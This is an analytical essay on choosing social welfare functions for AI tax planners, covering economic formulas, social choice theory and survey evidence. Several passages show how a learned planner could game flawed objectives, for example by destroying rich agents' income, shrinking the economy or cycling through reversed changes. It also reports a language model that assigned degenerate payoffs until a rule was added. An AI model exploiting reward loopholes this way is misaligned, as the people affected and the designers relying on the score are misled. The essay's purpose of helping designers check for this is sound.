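The need for a meaningful zero also arises outside tax policy. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model to maximise the geometric mean of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's. They choose this function from the same family partly because they want joint welfare to be zero whenever either side's is zero, which rules out every ε below 1. They also want the score to rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose. These requirements conflict when one side stays at zero, because the other side's gains then don't raise the score.

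An Atkinson parameter can also duplicate curvature already in the agents' utility functions. If the figures for A, B and C were coins, a planner adding up isoelastic utilities with curvature h would rank the policies exactly as the Atkinson formula does with ε = h. At Zheng and colleagues' curvature of 0.23, it would choose A. If each agent's utility is the square root of its coins (a curvature of 0.5) and the planner applies ε = 0.5 to those utilities, the result is the same as applying ε = 0.75 to the coins. A designer who sets the two parameters separately may end up with more aversion to inequality than intended.

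### What equality times productivity rewards

Zheng and colleagues define productivity as the total number of coins and equality as

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini

The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of incomes, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by 2N times total income. For four people, it can't exceed 0.75. Multiplying the coefficient by N/(N − 1) raises its maximum to 1, so equality, which is one minus the result, is 0 when one person has all the income and 1 when everyone has the same amount.

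Multiplying equality by productivity looks like a compromise between two goals, but the product simplifies to a weighted sum of incomes. Put the incomes in order, from x₁ for the poorest person to x_N for the richest. Among all the gaps, x_k counts positively against the k − 1 people below and negatively against the N − k people above, for a net count of 2k − N − 1. So

total income × Gini = sum over k of (2k − N − 1) x_k / N

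and therefore

equality × productivity = sum over k of [1 − (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1)] x_k = sum over k of 2(N − k)/(N − 1) × x_k

The k-th poorest person has a weight of 2(N − k)/(N − 1). For four people the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Under policy A, this gives 20 + 26.7 + 26.7 + 0 = 73.3, as in the table.

The richest person's income therefore has zero weight. Under policy C, the fourth person's income could rise from 38 to 38,000 without changing the score, because the fall in equality would exactly cancel the rise in productivity. With two people, the weights are 2 and 0, so the score is twice the lower income and ranks policies as maximin does. In larger groups, the score equals the number of people times the lower income in a pair, averaged over all possible pairs.

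Amartya Sen proposed a similar measure in 1976 to adjust national income for inequality. His measure is mean income times (1 − Gini), without the stretching factor. For four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Policy C still wins, but narrowly, with 34.0 against 33.1 for B and 26.3 for A. An extra coin for the richest person counts a seventh as much as one for the poorest, but it still raises the score, so Sen's measure meets the Pareto condition. The stretching factor removes the richest person's income from the score. This difference hardly matters in a large population, where Sen's weight on the richest person is also close to zero, but it matters more in the simulations Zheng and colleagues ran, which had only four or ten agents.

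The richest agent's earnings still matter under this score because the planner can tax them. The weights always add up to N, so sharing a coin of tax equally among N agents adds one point to the score. Taking that coin from the richest agent doesn't lower the score, so the net gain is a full point as long as that agent stays the richest. With four agents, taxing the second-richest adds a third of a point per coin, while taxing either of the other two lowers the score. The score therefore rewards collecting as much revenue as possible from the richest agent, subject to the tax's effects on what others earn.

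The score also leaves out effort, because it counts only coins. The least skilled builder in Gather-Trade-Build is better off resting once it has 1,000 coins, because the 10 coins from another house no longer make up for the labour. But if this builder is the poorest of four agents, building another untaxed house raises the score, equality times productivity, by 20 points. A policy that induced the builder to keep working would therefore score higher but leave the builder worse off. The Pareto entry in the table holds for incomes, but not for utilities that take labour into account.

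The choice of welfare function affected how Zheng and colleagues' benchmark taxes ranked. They tested the Saez tax, which comes from a standard theoretical formula, and a schedule adapted from the US federal income tax. The Saez tax always scored higher on their utilitarian objective, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

### Weighting utilities by inverse income

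Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Preferences*, describes the standard approach in optimal tax theory, which is to maximise a weighted sum or a concave function of utilities, and counts only the case with all weights equal to 1 as utilitarian. Zheng and colleagues use the word for any weighted sum of utilities, and their own version weights each agent by the inverse of its income:

W = (u₁/C₁ + u₂/C₂ + … + u_N/C_N) / (1/C₁ + 1/C₂ + … + 1/C_N)

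Dividing by the second bracket makes the weights add up to 1. The paper's results section describes the weights as based on pre-tax income, while its methods section uses the coins each agent holds. The examples below have no taxes and start agents with nothing, so the two amounts are equal. Agents with no coins would have an infinite weight, so any program using the formula needs a way to handle them at the start of a run.

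The intention is clearly to favour the poor, and the results for the three policies raise no concern. With curvature 0.23 and no labour, A scores 11.8, B 19.0 and C 18.7, so B ranks highest, as it does with the Nash product and the harmonic mean. The problem appears when only one of the two people's incomes changes. These are calculations from the published formula, not simulation results.

| Incomes | Utilities | Weights | Score |
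|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 6.35 and 43.73 | 0.909 and 0.091 | 9.75 |
| 10 and 200 | 6.35 and 75.49 | 0.952 and 0.048 | 9.64 |

The score falls even though the richer person has gained 100 coins and the poorer person has lost nothing. At the old weights, the richer person's extra utility would add 2.89 points. But doubling that person's income also cuts their weight by nearly half, and the lost weight moves to the poorer person, whose utility is much lower. This shift subtracts 2.99 points. The score can fall even when both people gain. For example, incomes of 10.1 and 200 score 9.73, which is still below the original score.

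Differentiating the formula shows when this happens. An extra coin for person i, with no extra work, lowers the score if

uᵢ − W > Cᵢ^(1−h)

Extra income for a person lowers the score when their utility exceeds the weighted average by more than their income raised to the power 1 − h. When the poorer of two people has 10 coins, the score peaks once the richer has about 109. If their incomes were 10 and 200, a planner could raise its score by destroying 91 of the richer person's coins.

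The Pigou-Dalton condition can fail as well. Incomes of 10, 300 and 1,000 score 11.92. If the richest person gives 100 coins to the middle one, the incomes become 10, 400 and 900, and the score falls to 11.86. An extra coin for either of these two people lowers the score, and it lowers the score more when it goes to the less rich of the two.

The problem disappears when utility has no curvature. If utility is the number of coins, each uᵢ/Cᵢ equals 1 and the formula reduces to the harmonic mean, N/(1/C₁ + … + 1/C_N), which meets both conditions. Utility also has no curvature in Zheng and colleagues' hours-only economy, where their planner learned almost the same taxes as the Saez formula gives. That agreement is good evidence about the learning method, but it doesn't test the welfare function in Gather-Trade-Build, where utility is curved.

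It is hard to tell from the formula alone how often the problem arose during training. Labour lowers an agent's utility without lowering its coins, which makes the inequality above harder to satisfy. In an untaxed run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the most skilled agent worked and earned the most and ended with the highest utility. If that agent had passed the threshold, a planner could have gained by discouraging it from earning more. But this would also have reduced the tax revenue shared with the others, so the net effect on the score could have been positive or negative.

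### The same weights without the division

The welfare function printed in the main text of *LLM Economist*, the simulation with language models as taxpayers and planner, is similar but leaves out the division:

W = u₁/z₁ + u₂/z₂ + … + u_N/z_N

Here z is pre-tax income, and u depends on after-tax income and hours worked. The paper gives no value for the curvature. With 0.23 and no taxes or labour costs, each term is

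u/z = (z^0.77 − 1)/(0.77 z)

This term rises until z is about 6.7 and then falls, so above that level a person who earns more contributes less to the score. Two workers earning 50,000 and 100,000 contribute 0.108 and 0.092, for a total of 0.200. If both incomes halve, the total rises to 0.234, so an economy in which everyone earns half as much scores about 17 per cent higher. The exact curvature makes little difference at incomes of this size, because even with a curvature of 0.01 the turning point is only about 105.

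The disutility of labour makes this worse. Karten and colleagues subtract ψl^δ from a worker's utility, where l is hours and ψ and δ are constants. If δ is above 1, each extra hour is more tiring than the last, so the disutility per unit of income falls as hours fall. Working less then raises both parts of u/z.

If we treat the figures for the three policies as untaxed incomes, the formula gives 2.16 for A, 2.15 for C and 2.09 for B. Policy A scores highest mainly because the first person earns only 10, which is close to the income at which u/z is greatest.

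Tax rebates allow a more extreme case. If a worker earns only 100 but has 10,000 after tax because of a rebate, that worker's term is 15.6, about as much as the combined terms of 145 workers who each earn and keep 50,000. A schedule could have an enormous score if it led a few people to nearly stop working and live on rebates.

None of this affects comparisons between tax schedules if people work the same hours under each. Pre-tax incomes are then constant, so the formula is an ordinary weighted sum with fixed weights, which meets the Pareto condition. The problem arises when taxes change how much people work, and a tax planner is meant to take those changes into account. In the runs that Karten and colleagues report, the share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable while the planner changed the taxes. This is some evidence that their planner did not raise its score by shrinking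 the economy, though a planner that searched more widely might do so.

An appendix to the same paper uses a different welfare function, the average of G(uᵢ), where G is an increasing function that usually flattens out as utility rises. James Mirrlees used this form when he founded modern optimal tax theory in 1971, and G can be chosen from the Atkinson family. With any such G, the score rises when one person's utility rises and the others' utilities stay the same. The formula in the main text doesn't have this property, because income affects both the weight and the utility.

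### Weights on gains and weights on levels

The inverse-income weights come from optimal tax theory, where they have a different role. In that theory, a welfare weight is the value to society of one more coin for a particular person. Karten and colleagues' appendix writes it as

gᵢ = G′(uᵢ) × ∂uᵢ/∂cᵢ

where c is after-tax income. The first factor is how much a little more utility for person i adds to welfare, and the second is how much utility one more coin brings. To decide whether a small tax change is worthwhile, a planner multiplies each person's gain or loss in coins by gᵢ and adds up the results. Saez's formula for tax rates uses weights of this kind, and Kleiner sets them to 1/z when he computes a Saez tax as a benchmark for the language-model planner.

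Using 1/C as the value of an extra coin is perfectly consistent. It means that welfare rises by 1/Cᵢ when person i gets one more coin, and the function with that slope is

W = log C₁ + log C₂ + … + log C_N

which ranks incomes as the Nash product does. With incomes of 10 and 100 it gives 6.91, and with 10 and 200 it gives 7.60, so the Pareto improvement now raises the score. This is also roughly the ranking of American income distributions that Eden and Mota Freitas (2023), in *Income Anonymity*, derive from two axioms.

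A designer might instead want to weight gains in utility by inverse income, 1/C. With curvature h, an extra coin adds C^(−h) to utility, so its weighted value is C^(−1−h). The welfare function with that slope is the sum of isoelastic utilities with curvature 1 + h. This weighting therefore has the same effect as raising the curvature from 0.23 to 1.23, and the resulting function meets both conditions.

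Both versions weight changes. The published formulas multiply the whole level of utility by the weight, so when income changes, the score changes in two ways:

change in W = (weights × changes in utility) + (utilities × changes in weights)

Optimal tax theory uses only the first part. The second part has no ethical purpose here, since a fall in someone's welfare weight doesn't make their life worse. But in the example with incomes of 10 and 200, it was large enough to reverse the result.

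Dropping the second part would let a learned planner earn reward for changes that are later reversed. Zheng and colleagues reward their planner for the change in W at each step. Suppose a designer replaced this with the weighted sum of the changes in utility, using the weights from the start of the step. If a person's income rises from 10 to 20 and then returns to 10, utility rises by 5.39 and falls by 5.39. The gain has a weight of 1/10 and the loss a weight of 1/20, so the planner receives a net reward of 0.27 even though the person's income ends where it started. Rewarding changes in a fixed function, such as the sum of logarithms, avoids this because the gains and losses cancel, apart from discounting.

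Another option is to fix the weights before training, for example by basing them on each agent's income in a run without taxes. The score then meets the Pareto condition whatever the planner does. But an agent who was poor in the untaxed run would keep a large weight after becoming rich, so transfers from rich to poor could lower the score.

### A check before training

A program can run most of the following checks in seconds, long before anyone trains a planner.

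1. **List the inputs.** Write down whether the formula uses income before or after tax, coins earned or coins held, and whether it includes labour. Then try zero and negative values, which can break a product or a weight of 1/C.

2. **Help one person at a time.** Start from incomes and hours like those the simulation produces. Give each person a small gain while everyone else stays the same, and record the change in the score. It should never fall. If it doesn't move, as with the richest person under equality times productivity, the designer should be able to defend that.

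3. **Move a coin from a richer person to a poorer one.** Try this for every pair, including pairs in which both are well off. Two-person examples would have missed the transfer problem with inverse-income weights.

4. **Change the whole economy.** Halve everyone's income, then restore it and double everyone's hours. The score should fall both times, unless the designer has deliberately excluded effort.

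5. **Change the units.** Measure income in cents instead of dollars, or add a constant to every utility. If the ranking of policies changes, the designer needs a reason for the units or the zero point.

6. **Go round in a circle.** Change the economy and change it back. Without discounting, the planner's rewards should add up to zero.

7. **Work out the exchange rates.** Calculate how much the planner would take from the richest person to give the poorest one more coin. People who would never have an opinion about ε can judge whether 13 coins for one is too many.

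8. **Keep checking during training.** Record every agent's utility next to the welfare score and look for pairs of policies where all the utilities move one way and the score moves the other. The planner may find cases that the designer didn't think to try. Zhu and colleagues asked their language model to estimate the payoffs to itself and the user before choosing a reply. In some cases it assigned both sides the same payoff for every combination of actions, which made the welfare calculation trivial, so they added a rule requiring the two payoffs to differ.

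## Grounds for preferring one welfare function to another

If utilities are positive, the Atkinson formula passes the checks on Pareto improvements and transfers at any positive ε. But it ranks policy A first at ε = 0.2, policy B first at ε = 1 and policy C first at ε = 3. More simulation runs would give better estimates of what each person gets under each policy, but a designer couldn't use them to choose ε, because ε sets how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

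### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can establish how to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. People's choices show how each person ranks their own options, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Economists of the time often treated it as a finding that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction, but Robbins thought this was an ethical assumption.

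Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 replied by making the assumption explicit. In their approach, a welfare function expresses an ethical view, which may be anyone's, and economists work out which policies follow from it. Training a planner is a way to do the second step.

Whoever codes the agents' rewards has already compared one agent's utility with another's, which Robbins thought science couldn't do. Suppose option X gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and option Y gives them 6 each. The table shows which option each of three welfare functions favours, before and after a change to one person's utility scale.

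| Welfare function | Utilities as coded | First person's utility doubled | 100 added to second person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Y (12 to 11) | X (21 to 18) | Y (112 to 111) |
| Nash product | Y (36 to 10) | Y (72 to 20) | X (1,010 to 636) |
| Maximin | Y (6 to 1) | Y (6 to 1) | X (10 to 6) |

The sum depends on the size of each person's units, and the product depends on where each person's zero is. Maximin depends on both, since multiplying the second person's utility by 100 would also make X the maximin choice.

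Neither change affects what the agents do. Doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change how it ranks its options, so the agent behaves the same way under every tax. Behaviour therefore cannot show which coding is right. Zheng and colleagues settled the matter by assumption when they gave all their agents the same utility formula. That assumption becomes a claim about people only when someone applies the results to a real economy.

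A designer could instead rescale each person's utility so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. If X and Y are the only options, they tie with a total score of 1 each. Adding an option Z that gives the two people utilities of 0 and 6 raises the first person's score for Y to 0.6, so Y now beats X by 1.6 to 1. Z breaks the tie even though no sensible planner would choose it, since Y is better for the first person and as good for the second.

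### Arrow's theorem

Another way to avoid comparing utilities is to use only each person's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this can't work in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out his five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
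- Ordering: the social ranking covers all the options and never goes round in a circle.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher socially.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail regardless of everyone else's.

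No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options. Majority voting, for example, fails the ordering condition. If three people rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

Measurable, comparable utility relaxes the independence condition by letting the rule use more information about each pair of options. Suppose one person prefers X and another prefers Y. Arrow's version lets the rule use only these rankings, while Amartya Sen's 1970 version also lets it use each person's utility from X and Y. If moving from X to Y lowers the first person's utility by 4 and raises the second's by 5, the sum of utilities is higher under Y. If the second person gained only 1, the sum would be higher under X, even though neither person's ranking would change. Options outside the pair still have no influence,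 and the other four conditions still hold.

Sen also proved that the impossibility remains even when we measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, if each person's scale can be stretched independently of everyone else's. A rule needs some comparison of utility between people, and different comparisons allow different welfare functions.

| What the rule can compare between people | A welfare function this allows |
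|---|---|
| Who is worse off | Maximin or leximin |
| Whose gain or loss is larger | Sum |
| Who is below a meaningful zero | Number of people below zero |
| All of these, on one common scale | Atkinson formula |

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers studied rules that can compare people's gains and losses in utility but not their levels of utility. They proved that such a rule must rank options by the sum of utilities if it also treats everyone alike, favours every Pareto improvement and meets Arrow's other conditions. Kevin Roberts analysed further kinds of utility comparison in 1980.

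Given these theorems, the choice between formulas depends on which comparisons of utility make sense, and that depends partly on what utility measures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, comparing felt pleasure across people is harder to justify than comparing resources. In a simulated economy, the agents' coins and hours are easy to compare, but the burden of an hour's work is not.

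### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

John Harsanyi gave two arguments for the sum in the 1950s, both based on choices under risk. His aggregation theorem starts from people who follow expected utility theory. Each has a utility function and prefers whichever lottery gives the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The planner follows the same theory with its own function W. Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be indifferent too. It follows that

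W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + β_N U_N + γ

where the βs and γ are constants. The reasoning is short. Two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must have the same score, so the score depends only on those expected utilities. A lottery that gives equal chances of two others has expected utilities halfway between theirs, and its score must be halfway between theirs as well. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way for every pair of lotteries and every mixture of them. If the planner also favours every Pareto improvement, the weights can all be positive. Making them equal requires impartiality and a common unit of utility.

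Welfare functions other than the sum of utilities can reject a policy that everyone prefers. For example, a safe policy gives two people a utility of 4 each, while a risky one gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other, depending on a fair coin toss. Both people prefer the risky policy because it gives each an expected utility of 5. A planner that maximises the expected value of the lowest utility chooses the safe policy, which scores 4 against 0. Adding the square roots of utilities also favours the safe policy, by 4 to about 3.2. Adding the utilities themselves favours the risky policy, by 10 to 8.

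In his second argument, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming each member of the chosen society and taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational observer would pick the society with the highest average utility. They would therefore choose Y, where the average is 6, over X, where it is 5.5.

Sen objected that the utilities in these theorems describe how people choose between lotteries, and may not measure how well off they are. Suppose wellbeing had a natural scale, but people were cautious and chose lotteries by the expected square root of their wellbeing. One option gives two people wellbeing of 81 and 1, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total wellbeing, 82 against 72. But under Harsanyi's theorem the planner adds the square roots, which favours the second option by 12 to 10. The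 theorem would then support maximising the sum of these utilities, rather than the sum of wellbeing that classical utilitarians maximise.

John Weymark formalized the objection. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he later considered a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He granted that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not accept that it settles the ethical question. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves gives a more radical reply, denying that "wellbeing" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own. On her view, 81 describes the first person's wellbeing no better than 9 does, so there is no separate total for Harsanyi to have missed. This reply is weaker if some other measure of wellbeing is credible, such as people's ratings of their satisfaction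 with life.

People may also disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that neither theorem extends well to Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which each person has their own probabilities. Unanimity can then rest on mistakes. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and their agreement is a poor reason for a planner to approve. In a simulated economy, the designer can avoid this problem by calculating everyone's expected utility from the program's actual probabilities.

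### Rawls and priority for the worse off

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but rejected utilitarianism. His parties choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position, talents or aims. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they have no basis for assigning probabilities to these. They are choosing for life, some positions would be intolerable, and they care much more about securing a decent minimum than about gains above it. Rawls argued that it is therefore reasonable for them to judge each arrangement by its worst position. He added that people can't be expected to stay committed to a society that lowers their prospects just because others gain more.

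Maximin applied to utilities captures only part of Rawls's theory. He measured people's positions by their primary goods, such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. He also put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of raising the position of the worst-off.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that maximin is an irrational way to deal with uncertainty. Under maximin, someone with a tedious job in New York who is offered an excellent one in Chicago would have to turn it down, because the plane might crash. He also thought that people with no information about their position should treat every position as equally likely, which again makes average utility the criterion. Rawls proposed maximin for a special case, not as a rule for everyday decisions, so the flight example does not address his proposal. That reply does not answer another of Harsanyi's objections,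 which is that maximin favours a gain to the worse-off person however small it is and however large the loss to the other. For example, it favours giving two people 1.1 each over giving them 1 and 1,000.

Prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1991, holds that every gain in utility counts, but that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The Atkinson formula, applied to utilities, expresses this view when ε is positive. Parfit contrasted the view with valuing equality for its own sake. If everyone else has a utility of 1, valuing equality for its own sake implies that reducing one person's utility from 10 to 1 is in one way an improvement, while prioritarians see nothing good in the change.

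Prioritarianism has trouble with the coin toss, though, because the square-root planner that overruled both people was prioritarian. It would also overrule someone living alone who preferred an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 4. The planner scores the gamble at about 1.6 and the sure 4 at 2, so it rejects the gamble even though nobody else is involved. A planner that takes square roots of expected utilities instead avoids this problem, and approves the two-person toss by about 4.5 to 4. But it gives no weight to the certainty that one of the two people will end with nothing.

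### Considerations that utilities leave out

All these functions are welfarist, meaning that they give two outcomes the same score whenever everyone has the same utilities in both. If two people each end with a utility of 6, the score is the same whether both earned what they have or one stole some of it from the other. People who think that effort deserves a reward, or that a thief has no right to the proceeds, need information that the utilities don't contain.

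Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) made the libertarian case that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. In his example, a million basketball fans each willingly pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer. If the distribution was fair beforehand, Nozick argued, it is hard to see what makes the new one unfair, and preserving any chosen pattern would require constant interference in people's lives. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that the resulting concentration of wealth also affects people who never agreed to it, including children not yet born.

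Fair procedures can matter too. Suppose two people have an equal need for something that only one of them can have. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that a utilitarian planner is indifferent between giving it to the first person and tossing a coin, since total utility is the same. Most people would think the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's theorem rules out this preference, because under expected utility theory a lottery between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. A planner could value equal chances for their own sake, but after the toss it would seem to have just as much reason to toss again.

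Sen showed in 1970 that individual rights can conflict even with unanimous preferences, a result now known as the liberal paradox. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. If each may decide about his own reading, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the ranking is circular.

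One solution is to disregard preferences about what other people read, as Harsanyi and Goodin proposed for malicious preferences. Another is to treat rights as limits on what the planner may do and leave the welfare function unchanged.

Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, try to bring considerations other than utility into tax theory. They weight people's gains and losses from a small tax change as usual, but do not derive the weights from an overall welfare function, so the weights can depend on these considerations. Libertarian weights, for instance, rise with the net tax a person pays and lead to no redistribution.

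Weights can also depend on what people would have done without the tax system. Suppose working earns 1 coin, a tax takes half of it to pay for benefits, and the cost of working varies evenly from 0 to 2 coins across the population. A quarter of people work. Half face a cost above 1 coin and wouldn't work even without taxes or benefits. The remaining quarter would work without taxes or benefits but don't now. Many voters regard this last group as undeserving, and Saez and Stantcheva model that attitude by giving the group a weight of zero. The average weight on people without work then falls by a third, which lowers the best tax rate. A utilitarian function can't distinguish the two groups without work, because everyone in them has the same income and utility.

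Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that using these flexible weights to judge many small tax changes implies rankings of tax systems that are far apart, and that those rankings can contradict one another. A learned planner rewarded for each small improvement could then keep earning reward by cycling through the same tax systems.

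### Inferring weights from existing policies

If philosophical argument leaves several functions standing, a designer might look for the weights that a society already uses. One way is to run tax theory in reverse. In Saez and Stantcheva's simplest case, the best flat tax rate is

τ = (1 − ḡ)/(1 − ḡ + e)

Here ḡ is the income-weighted average of people's welfare weights divided by their unweighted average. The elasticity e is the percentage change in total income when the share of each extra coin that people keep rises by 1 per cent. If a government sets a 40 per cent tax and e is 0.3, its ḡ must be 0.8. If e is 0.6, the same tax implies a ḡ of 0.6, which means a stronger preference for the poor. An error in estimating e can therefore be mistaken for a difference in values.

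Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) apply a more elaborate version to taxes on capital, consumption and labour, together with public debt. They find that the welfare function implied by French policy is more egalitarian than the American one and gives more weight to people with low incomes.

The same method can work for benefits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, study PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. They estimate how much different households gained in consumption, child health and schooling, then find the weights that best explain which households had priority. Indigenous households were more likely to receive the programme, but they also benefited much more from it, so the ranking implies no extra weight on them and perhaps a lower one. If one group gains three times as much as another, a planner would rank it first as long as its weight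 was more than a third of the other group's.

Weights inferred from an existing policy describe what the policy achieved, which may differ from what anyone intended or the public wanted. Lobbying and outdated laws can influence them. Training a planner on these weights would also reproduce the policy's faults, although planners are usually trained to find a better policy.

### Asking people directly

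Surveys avoid some of these problems. In 2012, Saez and Stantcheva asked about 1,100 Americans which of two families more deserved a $1,000 tax break. One earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax, while the other earned $40,000 and paid $5,000, so both had $35,000 left. A utilitarian who looks only at disposable income would call them equally deserving, and 37 per cent of respondents did, but 55 per cent chose the family that paid more tax. When both families paid $10,000 in tax, 56 per cent favoured the one with the lower income, contrary to the libertarian view that only taxes paid should matter.

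Respondents also rejected differences in enjoyment as a reason for redistribution. Only 4 per cent thought someone who greatly enjoys spending deserved the tax break more than a frugal person with the same income, although a utilitarian would give the money to whoever would benefit more from it.

In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) ran two experiments with real money, in which about 4,000 Americans decided how much to add to or take from the $1,500 given to each of two recipients whose actual incomes they knew. On average, participants were willing to take $1.50 from one person to give $1 to another with half the income. This is less redistribution than the common 1/income weights imply, which would allow taking $2, but several times more than the US tax schedule implies. The estimates correspond to a curvature between 0.3 and 0.6 in the isoelastic formula. Compared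 with these estimates, Zheng and colleagues' curvature of 0.23 with equal weights would be slightly less favourable to the poor, and weighting gains in utility by inverse income would be far more favourable to them.

These answers concern money, so they mix the falling value of an extra dollar with concern for the worse off. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, try to isolate that concern by asking about life satisfaction. They told 2,068 British adults that raising someone from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale was worth 100, and asked them to value the other steps relative to that. The median answer for raising someone from 9 to 10 was 49. Fitting the Atkinson formula to the answers gives an ε of 0.48, which would favour policy B.

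It is less clear how firmly the public holds this view. The 21 per cent of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them gave answers that imply an ε of about −0.1, which is close to a plain sum. The answers of the groups who understood the questions best imply an ε between 0.6 and 0.7.

Asking people to choose between gambles gives a very different answer. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, offered 300 British adults gambles between better and worse lives, both for themselves and for society. Layard and Oparina calculate that if raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, these choices make raising it from 8 to 10 worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how they are combined. The figure from Layard and Oparina's own survey is above 50. To match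 the gambles, the Atkinson formula needs an ε between roughly 1.8 and 3.3. The best policy is then B at the lower end of the range and C at the upper end. Surveys about income show a similar split, with ε usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers and between 1 and more than 3 when they compare whole societies.

People value some things that no ε can represent. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2023), in *Preferences for Rights*, told participants that a lottery had awarded something to one of two equally needy people, neither of whom knew the result. Participants could pay to stop the experimenters from running the lottery again. A second draw would make no difference to expected welfare, yet 46 per cent paid when the prize was something like bus tickets, and 53 per cent when it was health care or a lawyer. In another experiment, many paid to offer a choice that they were almost sure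 the recipient wouldn't use. Of those deciding about health care or lawyers, 73 per cent paid in at least one experiment. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, but confusion alone would not easily explain why they paid more often when the prize was a lawyer than when it was bus tickets.

### What opinion can justify

Layard and Oparina say that how much to care about inequality is an ethical question with no scientific answer. A policy can be unjust even if an accurate survey shows that most people favour it. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, likewise concludes that weights require judgement, because there is no objective way to compare people's wellbeing.

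Surveys can still test factual claims within ethical arguments. If everyone reasoned like Harsanyi's observer, they would dislike inequality as much as they dislike risk in their own lives. Cooper and colleagues found that people dislike inequality more. Harsanyi could reply that he was describing how a rational observer should choose, but he would then find it harder to claim that his thought experiment captures ordinary moral thinking. A designer who uses 1/income weights may be right, but needs an argument other than public opinion, because surveys show that most Americans want less redistribution than those weights imply.

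The best reason for consulting public opinion is that a tax planner affects people who disagree about justice, and they have a claim to influence its goals whether or not their views are correct. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* applies this to cost-benefit analysis. It accepts weights that correct for the lower value of an extra dollar to the rich, but leaves any further priority for the disadvantaged to democratically accountable decision makers. Their decisions can change with an election. US guidance under President Biden encouraged distributional weights in assessing regulations, and the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, according to Equitable Growth (2025), a Washington research centre.

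Someone must also decide how to combine conflicting opinions. Layard and Oparina use the median, on the principle that the median voter should decide. Duncan Black's 1948 theorem gives this some support. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the median favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other option. Values of ε might meet that condition. But many people also care about desert, rights and fair procedures, and their views on all of these together can't be placed on a single line. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, as they did for the three people ranking x, y and z.

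## Deciding what the planner can observe and change

A planner may be unable to reach the outcome that its welfare function ranks highest, because doing so can require facts about people that it can't observe. In tax theory, the main hidden facts are skill and effort. Someone who earns 100 coins may be a slow worker who put in ten hours or a fast one who put in five.

Suppose utility is coins earned minus the disutility of effort, which is half the square of the hours worked. One person earns 10 coins an hour and another earns 20. Left alone, they work 10 and 20 hours, where the effort of one more hour would lower their utility by as much as the pay would raise it. They earn 100 and 400 coins, and their utilities are 50 and 200.

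A maximin planner that sees skill keeps these hours and moves 75 coins to the less skilled person, which gives both a utility of 125. If the planner sees only income, the same plan lets each person choose between earning 100 coins and ending with 175, or earning 400 and ending with 325. The more skilled person can earn 100 coins in five hours and would then have a utility of 162.5 instead of 125. So both people earn 100, and the planner can't pay out the 350 coins it promised.

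Mirrlees built his 1971 tax model around this problem. Stantcheva (2016), in *Lecture 3*, writes his constraint as

c(n) − v(z(n)/n) ≥ c(n′) − v(z(n′)/n) for all skills n and n′

Here z(n) is the income the planner assigns to someone with skill n, c(n) is what that person ends up with, and v is the disutility of effort. The right-hand side is the utility the same person would get by posing as someone with skill n′. A plan that meets the constraint is incentive compatible, meaning nobody gains by pretending to have a different skill level.

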